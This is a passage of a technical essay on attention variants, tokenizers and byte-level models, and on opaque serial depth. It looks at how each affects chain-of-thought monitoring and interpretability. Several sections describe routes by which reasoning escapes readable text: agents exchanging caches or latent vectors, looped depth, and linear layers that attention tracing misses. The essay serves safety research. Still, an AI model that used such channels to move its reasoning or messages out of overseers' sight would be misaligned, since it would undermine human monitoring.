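| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 62 of 62 | None |
| K2-Horizon-375B | September 2026 | All | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 24 of 93 (26%) | KDA |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | August 2026 | 1 in 4 (25%) | Gated DeltaNet |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 10 of 70 (14%) | Sliding window |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 3 of 60 (5%) | Sparse |
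| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 0 of 45 | 34 KDA, 11 sparse |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | August 2026 | None | Compressed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 0 of 93 | 69 KDA, 24 sparse |

Hybrid models often use full attention in a quarter of their layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists three sizes of Qwen3.5, with full attention in 10 of 40, 12 of 48 and 15 of 60 layers. But the last three rows of the table show that a model can be strong without any full attention.

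All eleven of the leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 still look up earlier text by storing separate entries for it and selecting or weighing them by content. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes an alternative that none of the eleven uses, which combines linear layers with sliding windows only. Its memory stops growing, but anything outside the window survives only in the compressed state. A forecaster applying the dependence rule would have been right to bet on content-based lookup, but wrong to bet on the 2017 formula in every layer.

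The incentive to replace full attention depends on text length. Linear attention becomes faster than full attention at roughly 8,000 tokens, and agents and long chains of thought now routinely go far beyond that. If developers could do the same work with short texts, much of the benefit of replacing full attention would disappear.

### Two bets on the transformer

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public wager on transformers. Frankle's side wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on January 1, 2027. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager, gave this a 64% chance in April 2026. On Metaculus' similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), the forecast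 was 98% in October 2025, though only 19 people had contributed.

Part of the difference may be that the wager doesn't define "Transformer-like". A Manifold trader asked about hybrids like Jamba and was told that a combination counts if the added components wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. It's unclear whether Gated DeltaNet is a breakthrough. Another trader dropped a bet against transformers because research seemed to be turning from new architectures to reinforcement learning. Given how many architectures changed in 2026, that was a poor reason to drop the bet, though the bet may still have been a bad one.

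The alignment researcher Leo Gao wrote more careful terms for Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which was due to settle on January 2, 2026. The answer is yes if the best language model is "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and no if its design differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. If that comparison is too close to call, the answer is yes. Traders put the chance of yes at 97% in December 2025.

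Kimi K3 would probably count as a transformer under Gao's terms. It alternates layers that mix positions with feedforward units, and a quarter of the mixing layers still use full attention. It would also pass the test in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which requires attention to do most of the mixing between positions but allows linear attention. It would fail a test that required most layers to weigh individual tokens.

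If Moonshot replaced K3's 69 linear layers with Mamba-2, most of the mixing would come from a state-space model, and K3 would no longer be a transformer under the third market's definition. But that definition accepts Lightning Attention, which differs from Mamba-2 only in that it keeps $\gamma$ fixed. Classifying the two differently for this reason reflects the history of their names more than what the models do.

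The models that hold most records are closed, so if one of them were a hybrid with no full attention, Frankle and Rush might not be able to tell who had won their bet.

### Reading attention in a hybrid

Researchers who trace attention patterns need to know whether a layer still records where its information came from, not who wins either bet. The substitutes for attention differ a great deal in this.

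Sparse attention may even make tracing easier. In K3.1 Pro's sparse layers, a position outside the 2,048 selected ones contributes exactly nothing to that lookup, whereas full attention can spread small weights over a million positions that together matter. Researchers would also have to study the index, since it determines what the model can find. DeepSeek's compressed entries make tracing harder, because a large weight on an entry that merges 128 tokens identifies a passage but not a word. Researchers can trace the information further back through the merging weights, but these differ for each number in the vector, so no single value measures how much a token contributed.

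Linear layers never compute attention weights over earlier tokens, but researchers can reconstruct something similar. For Lightning Attention, the output is

$$\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{\,t-s}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s,$$

so the factor in front of $v_s$ measures how much token $s$ contributed. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these factors can be negative and need not add up to 1. Gated DeltaNet is harder, because what it writes for one token depends on what the state already held. In the debt example, the update for Cem was 1.6 only because Ana's and Ben's entries already returned 7.4. (Carrying a state forward in this way also affects how long a chain of computation can run without passing through readable text.)

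Looking only at the full or sparse layers of a hybrid model is risky, because information can also pass through the linear layers without appearing in the attention patterns. K3 has almost three times as many linear layers as full ones. A researcher who finds no attention to a suspicious instruction therefore can't conclude that the model ignored it.

MiniMax's engineers thought they could limit the damage from sliding windows by keeping full attention in the retrieval heads, but considered it nearly impossible to find all of those heads by intuition. DuoAttention, a method that Tan and colleagues describe, finds them by training instead. It gives each head a gate between full attention and a version that uses less compute and sees only the first few tokens and the recent ones. It adjusts the gates to keep the model's output the same, then keeps full attention only in the heads whose trained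 gates select it. The gates therefore measure how much the model's output depends on full attention in each head. Interpretability researchers could also use these measurements to judge which heads developers are likely to keep, and so which ones are worth learning to read.

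## Tokenized text as the interface

A language model's interface has two features that developers could change separately. The first is text, the medium in which the model exchanges information with people, software and other models. The second is the vocabulary, the fixed list of word pieces into which a tokenizer cuts that text. Developers could replace the word pieces with single letters, and the model would still write ordinary English. They could also keep an ordinary vocabulary but have two copies of the model send each other vectors that nobody can read instead of text.

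### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Suppose a tiny text contains "cat" five times, "hat" four times, "cats" three times and "chat" twice.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 14 | c-at, h-at, c-at-s, c-h-at |
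| 2 | c + at | 8 | cat, h-at, cat-s, c-h-at |
| 3 | h + at | 6 | cat, hat, cat-s, c-hat |
| 4 | cat + s | 3 | cat, hat, cats, c-hat |

Four merges shorten the text from 47 letters to 16 tokens. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text, so "that" becomes "t" and "hat". Real vocabularies come from many more merges. GPT-2's had 50,257 tokens, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). With Llama 3's larger vocabulary, a token covers 4.57 bytes of English on average. (A byte holds one English letter, and a Chinese character takes three bytes.)

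The model receives "chat" as two ID numbers that don't reveal the word's letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. Because merges follow frequency, a tokenizer might keep a common number like "2024" whole but split "2057" into "205" and "7". Some tokenizers split all numbers into groups of up to three digits, but if they count from the left, 1234 becomes "123" and "4", and the "123" stands for 1,230.

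The fourth merge creates another problem. Because "cats" is now a single token, the token "cat" is almost never followed by the token "s" in the training data. If a user's prompt stops at "three black cat", the model will assign "s" a low probability.

### What the vocabulary contributes

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) adds the supposed benefits of tokens one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training on four times as much text for the same computation helped a lot, even though the model did so only for the first 50,000 training steps. Marking where each word piece begins or ends also helped, though an end marker partly gives away the next byte. Adding 70 million vocabulary-like parameters helped only slightly, and predicting whole word pieces instead of bytes made the model worse.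 The main benefits therefore seem to be shorter sequences and sensible boundaries, and neither requires a fixed vocabulary.

In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models perform when characters aren't grouped into larger tokens. They trained 320 models with different tokenizers and compared their loss in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. With $10^{19}$ training operations, the best character-level model had a loss of 1.27 and the best BPE model 1.06. With $2\times10^{21}$ operations, the losses were 0.90 and 0.85.

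The gap in loss shrank by almost three quarters, but this exaggerates how fast character-level models are catching up, because all losses fall more slowly as models improve. Interpolating between the published results indicates that character-level models needed about eight times as much computation as BPE models to reach the same loss at budgets of $1$ to $2\times10^{20}$, and about six times as much at $5\times10^{20}$ and above.

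The particular vocabulary mattered much less. When Limisiewicz and colleagues disabled 90% of the BPE vocabulary, the loss at the largest budget was 0.8466, compared with 0.8479 for the full vocabulary. In a separate set of 988 models, where they could freely adjust how bytes were grouped, the best average group size was close to 4 bytes and fell slowly as budgets grew.

### Grouping bytes without a vocabulary

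Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) at Meta developed the Byte Latent Transformer, which uses a small model to estimate how hard each next byte is to predict. It starts a new group of bytes, called a patch, wherever the difficulty is high. In the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the "M" is hard to predict but the rest of "Mozart" is easy, so it makes sense to process those letters together. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes the vectors, and another small network turns the results back into bytes.

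Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, also removed the separate model for finding boundaries. Their H-Net starts a new chunk where the vectors of neighboring bytes differ enough, and it learns how to compare them as the rest of the model trains. Its chunks averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokenizer, although their target was 6.

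Their experiments include both a removal test and a replacement test. With the same text and computation, a transformer with GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 53.3 on seven benchmarks, a plain byte-level transformer scored 44.1, and H-Net scored 53.6. So $L$, the capability lost on removal, was about 9 points, and H-Net recovered all of it. In a larger model, a second level of chunking raised the average further.

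Another approach is to convert a finished model. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) started from Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They added small networks that read and write bytes, and trained these to imitate the old tokenizer while keeping the main transformer frozen. They then trained everything together on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

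| Substitute | Size | Test | With tokenizer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte Latent Transformer | 8B | Average of seven benchmarks | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| H-Net, one level of chunks | 1.3B | Average of seven benchmarks | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two levels of chunks | 1.6B | Average of seven benchmarks | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| Bolmo | 7B | Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Bolmo | 7B | Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
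| Bolmo | 7B | Spelling and handling letters | 56.0 | 75.1 |

The first three rows compare models trained with equal computation. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's remaining losses to continued training in general, not to the switch to bytes. Bolmo's training data included spelling exercises, but it still handled letters better than a copy of Olmo 3 trained on the same data.

Later results are more mixed. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters directly on bytes, without patches. The byte models had a lower loss than word-piece models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss than word-piece models trained with the same amount of computation. Passing the input through the word-piece models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so bytes seem to help largely by making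 a model compute more.

Word-like units also reappeared inside the byte models. When a 1-billion-parameter model copied a string of words without spaces, its middle layers attended mostly to positions near the ends of words. The model performed almost as well, without retraining, when seven of its 28 layers worked on averages of about four bytes each.

Comparisons between bytes and tokens are easy to get wrong. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes a BPE model that scored 0.600 bits per byte on code in a fair test but 0.843 when the test passages were longer than those it had trained on, which would have made the byte model look better by comparison. In fair tests at 350 million parameters, the byte model did better at manipulating characters, the BPE model did better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the other tasks.

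Researchers have also tried rendering text as an image and cutting the image into patches. DeepSeek-OCR, a 2025 model, reads pages this way and can represent a page with fewer vectors than the page's text has tokens. But it still writes ordinary tokens, so the image replaces the vocabulary only for input.

### Why the tokenizer has lasted

No frontier model of 2026 is publicly known to have dropped its tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on word pieces. Anthropic has since replaced its tokenizer with another one, and said that the same text could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Claude Opus 4.7. The programmer Simon Willison measured 1.46 times as many on one long prompt. Playcode's *real price of frontier models* reports that a test text was billed as exactly the same number of tokens on Claude Fable 5 and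 Opus 5 as on Opus 4.8, which suggests that they use the same tokenizer. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, according to the documentation for *QT VI.6.4*, a different tokenizer.

Less is public about GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. OpenAI released a new version of its BPE library, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, in August 2026 (Jain, 2026), but this doesn't establish what Astra uses. Per-token prices don't establish it either, because a company could bill in tokens no matter what its model reads.

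In the inequality for replacing a feature, the capability that stays lost is $(1-R)L$. If $R$ is about 1, as in the H-Net experiment, this term is close to zero, and the developer should switch whenever the other benefits $B$ exceed the switching cost $C$. For most customers $B$ has been small. Better spelling matters little if a model can write a short program to count letters, and developers can also improve the tokenizer or add spelling exercises. Lower operating costs would matter more. Pagnoni and colleagues estimate that patches of 8 bytes would save nearly half the computation needed to run a model, but larger patches made their 8-billion-parameter models somewhat less accurate.

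Meanwhile $C$ has been high. The common training software uses BPE by default and runs it very efficiently. Minixhofer and colleagues think the main obstacle is that developers of word-piece models keep improving their data, architecture and later training, and anyone building a byte model from scratch would have to match all those improvements. They also warn that two models that need the same number of operations can run at different speeds on real chips.

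A cautious developer also has reason to doubt that $R$ is 1, since the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. If the substitute recovered only 90% of a 9-point loss at frontier scale, the developer would give up about a point on its benchmarks to get better spelling.

The vocabulary has therefore lasted in much the same way as Adam, because its replacements have not offered enough to justify the trouble. This protection is weak because conversion lowers $C$. Minixhofer and colleagues could even reuse Olmo 3's later training by adding the weight changes from its instruction training to Bolmo. This raised Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions from 31.1 to 67.4, compared with 66.9 for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. If byte models became clearly cheaper to run, a company could probably switch to them within one generation of models.

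### Text as a medium

An AI company can change its models' token vocabulary without asking anyone, but many people outside the company depend on text. Users write requests and read answers. Programs accept commands, code and structured data as text, and most of what models learn from is writing. Text also lets an agent hand its work to a person or another company's model without special preparation. A developer who abandoned text would have to persuade users and other developers to change, or build a translator for each of them.

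Computer use through screenshots is the most visible departure from text. In the training process Raschka describes, software gives the model a task and a screenshot, the model chooses a click or keystroke, and the software carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and that outcome is the training signal. Models learned to use programming interfaces and command lines first because these are already text, but many programs have neither.

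When an AI system uses screenshots as well as text, people can still follow its work, because they can look at the same pictures and check each click. A monitor that reads only text would miss part of what happened, so developers would need one that also understands images. People can listen to speech, and software can transcribe it, although a transcript leaves out tone. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, defines readable media broadly, including code, images and audio, provided that the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand.

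### Agents that exchange internal states

Text is most vulnerable to replacement in communication between agents. Normally, one agent turns its internal state into words, and the next agent must process those words from the beginning. The first agent could instead pass on its key-value cache, the stored keys and values that attention uses. The second agent could then continue as if it had read the same text itself.

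The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 such methods, which send caches, other internal vectors or mixtures of word vectors. According to *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most multi-agent systems still communicate in natural language, but exchanging internal states avoids the work of writing text and reading it again.

The simplest versions work only between copies of the same model, because another model's layers work with different numbers. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to such copies. Other researchers are developing ways to translate caches between models, and *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) also mentions hybrids that keep some text so that people have more control.

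Caches are also much larger than text. In the 60-layer configuration from the discussion of attention, each token takes about 246 kilobytes, so a 1,000-token message would take about 246 megabytes as a cache and less than 5 kilobytes as English text. *KVMARK* (2026) cites a method that sends only 10–20% of the positions, but that would still be at least 25 megabytes. Sending that much data may be acceptable inside one data center, but text is far more practical between companies.

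For oversight, it matters whether the agents only share caches or also reason in vectors. Sharing a cache hides the message, but it doesn't by itself allow a longer chain of hidden computation. Anything one agent stores at layer 10 can affect only layer 10 and later layers in the next agent, as it would inside a single model. The chain gets longer if an agent feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input, in place of a token.

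*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a team of four agents in which the first three reason in vectors and pass on their caches, and only the last one writes text. If each of the first three took 10 reasoning steps in a 40-layer model (invented numbers), information could pass through about $3\times10\times40=1{,}200$ layers before any readable text appeared. If the agents reasoned and communicated in text instead, information would pass through at most 40 layers between one token and the next.

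A company that runs many copies of one model on its own servers has the most to gain from this and can do it without anyone else's agreement. Messages to users and outside software will probably stay readable for much longer than messages between those copies. A safety method that relies on reading messages between agents therefore needs a separate forecast from the one for text in general.

### Which methods need the vocabulary

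Monitors that read a model's reasoning, and investigators who go through its notes and messages, need only readable text. Both would work as well on a byte-level model as on a tokenized one, provided the words kept their usual meanings. A token vocabulary doesn't guarantee that words keep those meanings, because developers can add tokens with no human meaning and let the model reason with them. Redwood Research does not count such output as readable.

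Some interpretability methods depend on the vocabulary. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer to show which tokens the model would predict from it. In a model with word pieces, this might reveal that "Mozart" is already a likely prediction, while in a plain byte model it would show only "M". In H-Net or Bolmo, the main transformer's vectors don't correspond to a fixed list of outputs, so researchers would have to run the small output network to see what text they lead to.

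Methods that trace information to particular tokens would need new units. Wang and colleagues found word-like positions inside byte models, which suggests that such units exist, but researchers would have to locate them in each model instead of taking them from the tokenizer.

Probes don't need a vocabulary, though changing the tokenizer alters the positions at which researchers apply them. Some probes might still work after a model is converted. Olmo 3's instruction training still worked when added to Bolmo, so the two models' internal representations are probably similar. Researchers could test this directly by training a probe for deception on Olmo 3 and applying it, unchanged, to Bolmo.

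## Whether hard problems need written reasoning

The argument that capability depends on readable reasoning starts from a limit of the transformer. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in.

The limit applies to what computer scientists call serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before, not to the total amount of work. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. Scrambling a number 1,000 times with a complicated function is different, because the second scrambling can't begin until the first has finished.

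### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what a transformer can compute with chains of different lengths. One kind of problem it covers is tracking a machine that has a few possible states. For example, a ball is under one of five cups, the input lists $n$ swaps of the cups, and the task is to find where the ball ends up. A transformer that has to answer straight after reading the list can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve however long the input is. If a widely believed conjecture holds, the cup problem is not in that class. With a chain of thought, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap, and every step is easy.

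| Written steps for an input of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most; still not whether a route connects two points in a one-way street network |
| About $n$ | The cup problem, and any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| Up to some power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

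Merrill and Sabharwal showed what longer chains can do by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. Very short chains seem to add little. They found no concrete reasoning problem that would benefit from a chain on the order of $\log_2 n$ tokens, where $n$ is the input length. For an input of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a related result by Li and colleagues that a transformer with a constant number of layers can use a chain of thought to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise take proportionally many layers.

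These theorems concern idealized transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. They also compare a fixed number of layers with inputs of unlimited length, which makes them less relevant to real models. Two swaps in a row equal one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 131,072 swaps this takes 17 rounds, and a model with 94 layers may well have room for them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a model needs a chain of thought for any list of swaps it is likely to be given.

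The argument is stronger for problems that have no known shortcut of this kind. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning when actions have partly random results. A computer can solve a standard version of this problem in polynomial time, but if widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit whose depth grows only as $\log n$ can solve it.

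### From the theorems to a safety argument

Korbak and colleagues based much of their hope for monitoring on this limit. They distinguish tasks that a model can't complete without a chain of thought from tasks on which it only tends to write one. They consider the tendency less robust, since later training could weaken it. The architecture makes the chain necessary on hard enough tasks, but only habits from pretraining keep it understandable.

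Emmons and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that monitoring is useful when a task is hard enough that the model needs its chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore grades how clear and complete chains are on challenging tasks that the model solves. Easy tasks would be a poor test because the model may need little or none of what it writes.

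Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the chain of thought, and that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, but they don't expect every dangerous action to, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

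### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the argument into a quantity, *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through something interpretable, such as a written token. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. The researchers instead treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and look for the longest path through it:

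$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \text{length}(P).$$

Here $f$ is the function the network computes, $C$ ranges over circuits that compute it, and $P$ is a path from an input to an output. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of learned parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table could answer any question in a few steps.

The smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes 4 steps, because it also needs two rounds of addition to combine four products. The output takes 3 steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which brings the total to 9.

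Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so in practice the method gives upper limits on depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The largest model is 27 times the size of the smallest, but its upper limit is only about 2.6 times as high.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a version at Redwood Research in which only output that meets Redwood's definition of readable media interrupts the path. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

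$$\text{layers}\times\big(4\lceil\log_2\text{width}\rceil+\lceil\log_2\text{context}\rceil+17\big),$$

where the width is the length of each vector, the context is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding in pairs, since a sum of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. A model with 94 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of

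$$94\times(4\times12+17+17)=94\times82=7{,}708.$$

The length of the text has little effect on the number of steps. Extending the context eightfold, to about a million tokens, adds 3 steps per layer, which raises the total by less than 4%. Changing how the model uses its layers can have a much larger effect.

| System, with the same width and context | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|
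| 94 layers, each used once per token | 7,708 |
| The same model after writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 7,708 |
| 94 layers, run twice per token | 15,416 |
| 47 layers, run twice per token | 7,708 |
| 94 layers and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 7,708,000 |

With 10,000 written tokens, a path through the whole computation can have about 77 million steps, but it passes through readable text at least once every 7,708 steps. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its last vector back in as the next input, so the path doesn't pass through readable text.

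Older recurrent networks also have long opaque paths, because they carry an internal state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their depth grows as $(L+T)\log D$, compared with $L(\log T+\log D)$ for a transformer, where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the width. If we ignore constants, the example above gives depths of about 1.6 million for the recurrent network and 2,700 for the transformer.

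Among open-weight models that write out a chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have increased computation mainly by having models write more. Redwood finds it somewhat concerning that Kimi K3's Gated DeltaNet layers give it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. But it attributes DeepSeek-V4 Pro's high figure to a fault in the definition of depth, because very small computations account for most of that figure. Redwood's measure also allows different operations from the one used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so numbers from the two are not directly comparable.

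A more serious limitation for monitoring is that depth doesn't depend on what the written tokens mean. If reinforcement learning made a model's chain of thought illegible, its depth on Redwood's measure would stay the same. Redwood accepted this so that a company could calculate the depth of a planned model before training it.

### How looping adds depth

If $F$ is the block of layers that a looped transformer repeats and $h_r$ the vector after $r$ passes, then

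$$h_{r+1}=F(h_r).$$

A looped model's second pass starts with what the first pass worked out. Suppose someone asks who the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was. A model might identify Mary Shelley at layer 30 but store its knowledge of her mother in layer 20 (the numbers are invented). An ordinary model has already passed layer 20 by the time it identifies the author, but it could write "Mary Shelley" and use layer 20 while processing those words. A looped model could use layer 20 on its second pass without writing the name first. An ordinary model could do without writing the name too if training had also stored the second fact in a later layer, so a looped model avoids having to learn some facts twice.

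Looping multiplies the depth of the repeated block by the number of passes, but the depth doesn't keep growing as the model writes. Each new token starts again at the first layer, and results computed late in the last pass for one token can reach the first pass for the next only through the written token. Latent reasoning removes this restriction. Still, Redwood notes that even doubling the depth by looping would equal years of growth in depth at the usual rate.

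More depth doesn't automatically lead a model to write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two looped models from the Ouro family at 4 and 8 passes. On most of eight tasks, they wrote about the same number of tokens at either setting. Training that rewarded short answers might change this, since it would favor models that do more of the work in the extra passes and less in the text.

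### Tests without written reasoning

A model's depth limits what it could do between tokens, but it may use that depth well or badly. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested this directly in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (also known as *Think Fast*). They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 benchmarks, with prompts and output formats that kept the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

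They measured a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, and estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this *time horizon* was about 3 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, although the data were compatible with anything from 167 to 691 days. If the median trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Earlier research had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models did with written reasoning, so until then written reasoning seemed to be adding more and more to what models could do.

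Many of the human times are estimates. Where Ward and colleagues had no records of how long people took and ran no trials, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier used Claude Opus 4.5 in the same way in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He estimated that model's horizon in competition mathematics at 3.5 minutes, with horizons doubling every 9 months.

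In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. That would be 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's, or two to four years of progress at the earlier rate. Even the low end of the paper's wider range for Astra, 8 minutes, is above the median forecast for 2028.

Astra's horizon was hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, and there were few long tasks on which it could fail. A curve fitted to the shorter-answer benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours. To compensate for the lack of long tasks, the researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Adding only one imaginary benchmark of two-hour tasks would have given about 1.1 hours.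 Adding none, and leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied, gave 9.2 minutes.

One reader objected that the data gave no reason to assume those failures. The researchers replied that Astra already did poorly on some fairly short puzzles, so it would presumably fail on much longer ones. That seems reasonable, but the number depends partly on how many failures they assumed.

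A time horizon also isn't a sharp boundary. The fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success on a task of length }t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{a}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon. With the fitted values $h=18.7$ minutes and $a=0.554$, Astra would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 1.5 minutes, and still on about a third of those that take an hour. A safety argument that requires a model to fail nearly always without its chain therefore needs tasks far beyond the horizon.

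Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average gain was 19.5 percentage points. This comparison is better evidence of improvement than either horizon, although the researchers used a different prompt for Astra.

| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
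| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The December 2026 figures from UK AISI agree with this fairly well. 凤凰网科技 reported them as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. However, they cover only mathematics and are based on strong competition students, who need less time than most people.

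### Why Astra improved

Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which would be an obvious explanation for its lower monitorability, but OpenAI has not confirmed the design. Astra made some of its largest gains on tasks with several dependent steps, as expected from a deeper model. Redwood says the cause of the lower monitorability is unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

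The pattern of gains is only suggestive. Astra also improved by 25 points on science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, but by only 6 points on Sudoku, which people solve through long chains of deductions. The lookup test went up to 10 steps, and a model with dozens of layers might manage that many without looping. According to Sify, Raschka considers the connection between looping and Astra's hidden reasoning much weaker than some headlines suggested.

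Another experiment on Astra indicates that depth isn't the only constraint. The researchers added counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question, and 500 of them raised the model's score in competition mathematics by 12.4 points. The researchers chose the numbers beforehand, so the numbers couldn't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. They gave the model more positions to work at in parallel, with almost no increase in depth. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from the extra positions, regardless of what the words mean.

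OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which also limits how much looping could explain. If that is accurate and covers Astra, the model can't be performing thousands of latent steps per token. But the relevant comparison is with GPT-5.5, whose depth is not public. Pachocki's statement would still be true if GPT-5.5 had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, which would make Astra four times as deep as GPT-5.5. He also did not say exactly how OpenAI measures depth.

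A small increase in depth could still produce a large increase in the time horizon, because the time a person takes on a problem doesn't measure how many serial steps it requires. Someone may spend half an hour mostly recalling facts, trying alternatives and doing arithmetic, much of which a network can do in parallel. One or two more serial steps could then let a model finish many problems that a slightly shallower one could not. For the same reason, the horizon could rise a great deal with no change in depth.

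Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 monitoring paper, later worked at OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that he attributed Astra's lower monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent, not to "architecture changes". He was better placed to know than outside researchers, but the article gives no measurements that would separate the two causes.

OpenAI's November 2026 study linked better next-token prediction to better reasoning without a chain of thought, which makes this explanation more specific. The link is plausible because written text often leaves out the working. If a page says that 347 × 28 = 9,716 without showing steps, a model can predict the digits reliably only by doing the calculation internally or remembering the answer. Books and articles contain many less obvious cases, in which a sentence follows from earlier ones through reasoning the writer did not spell out.

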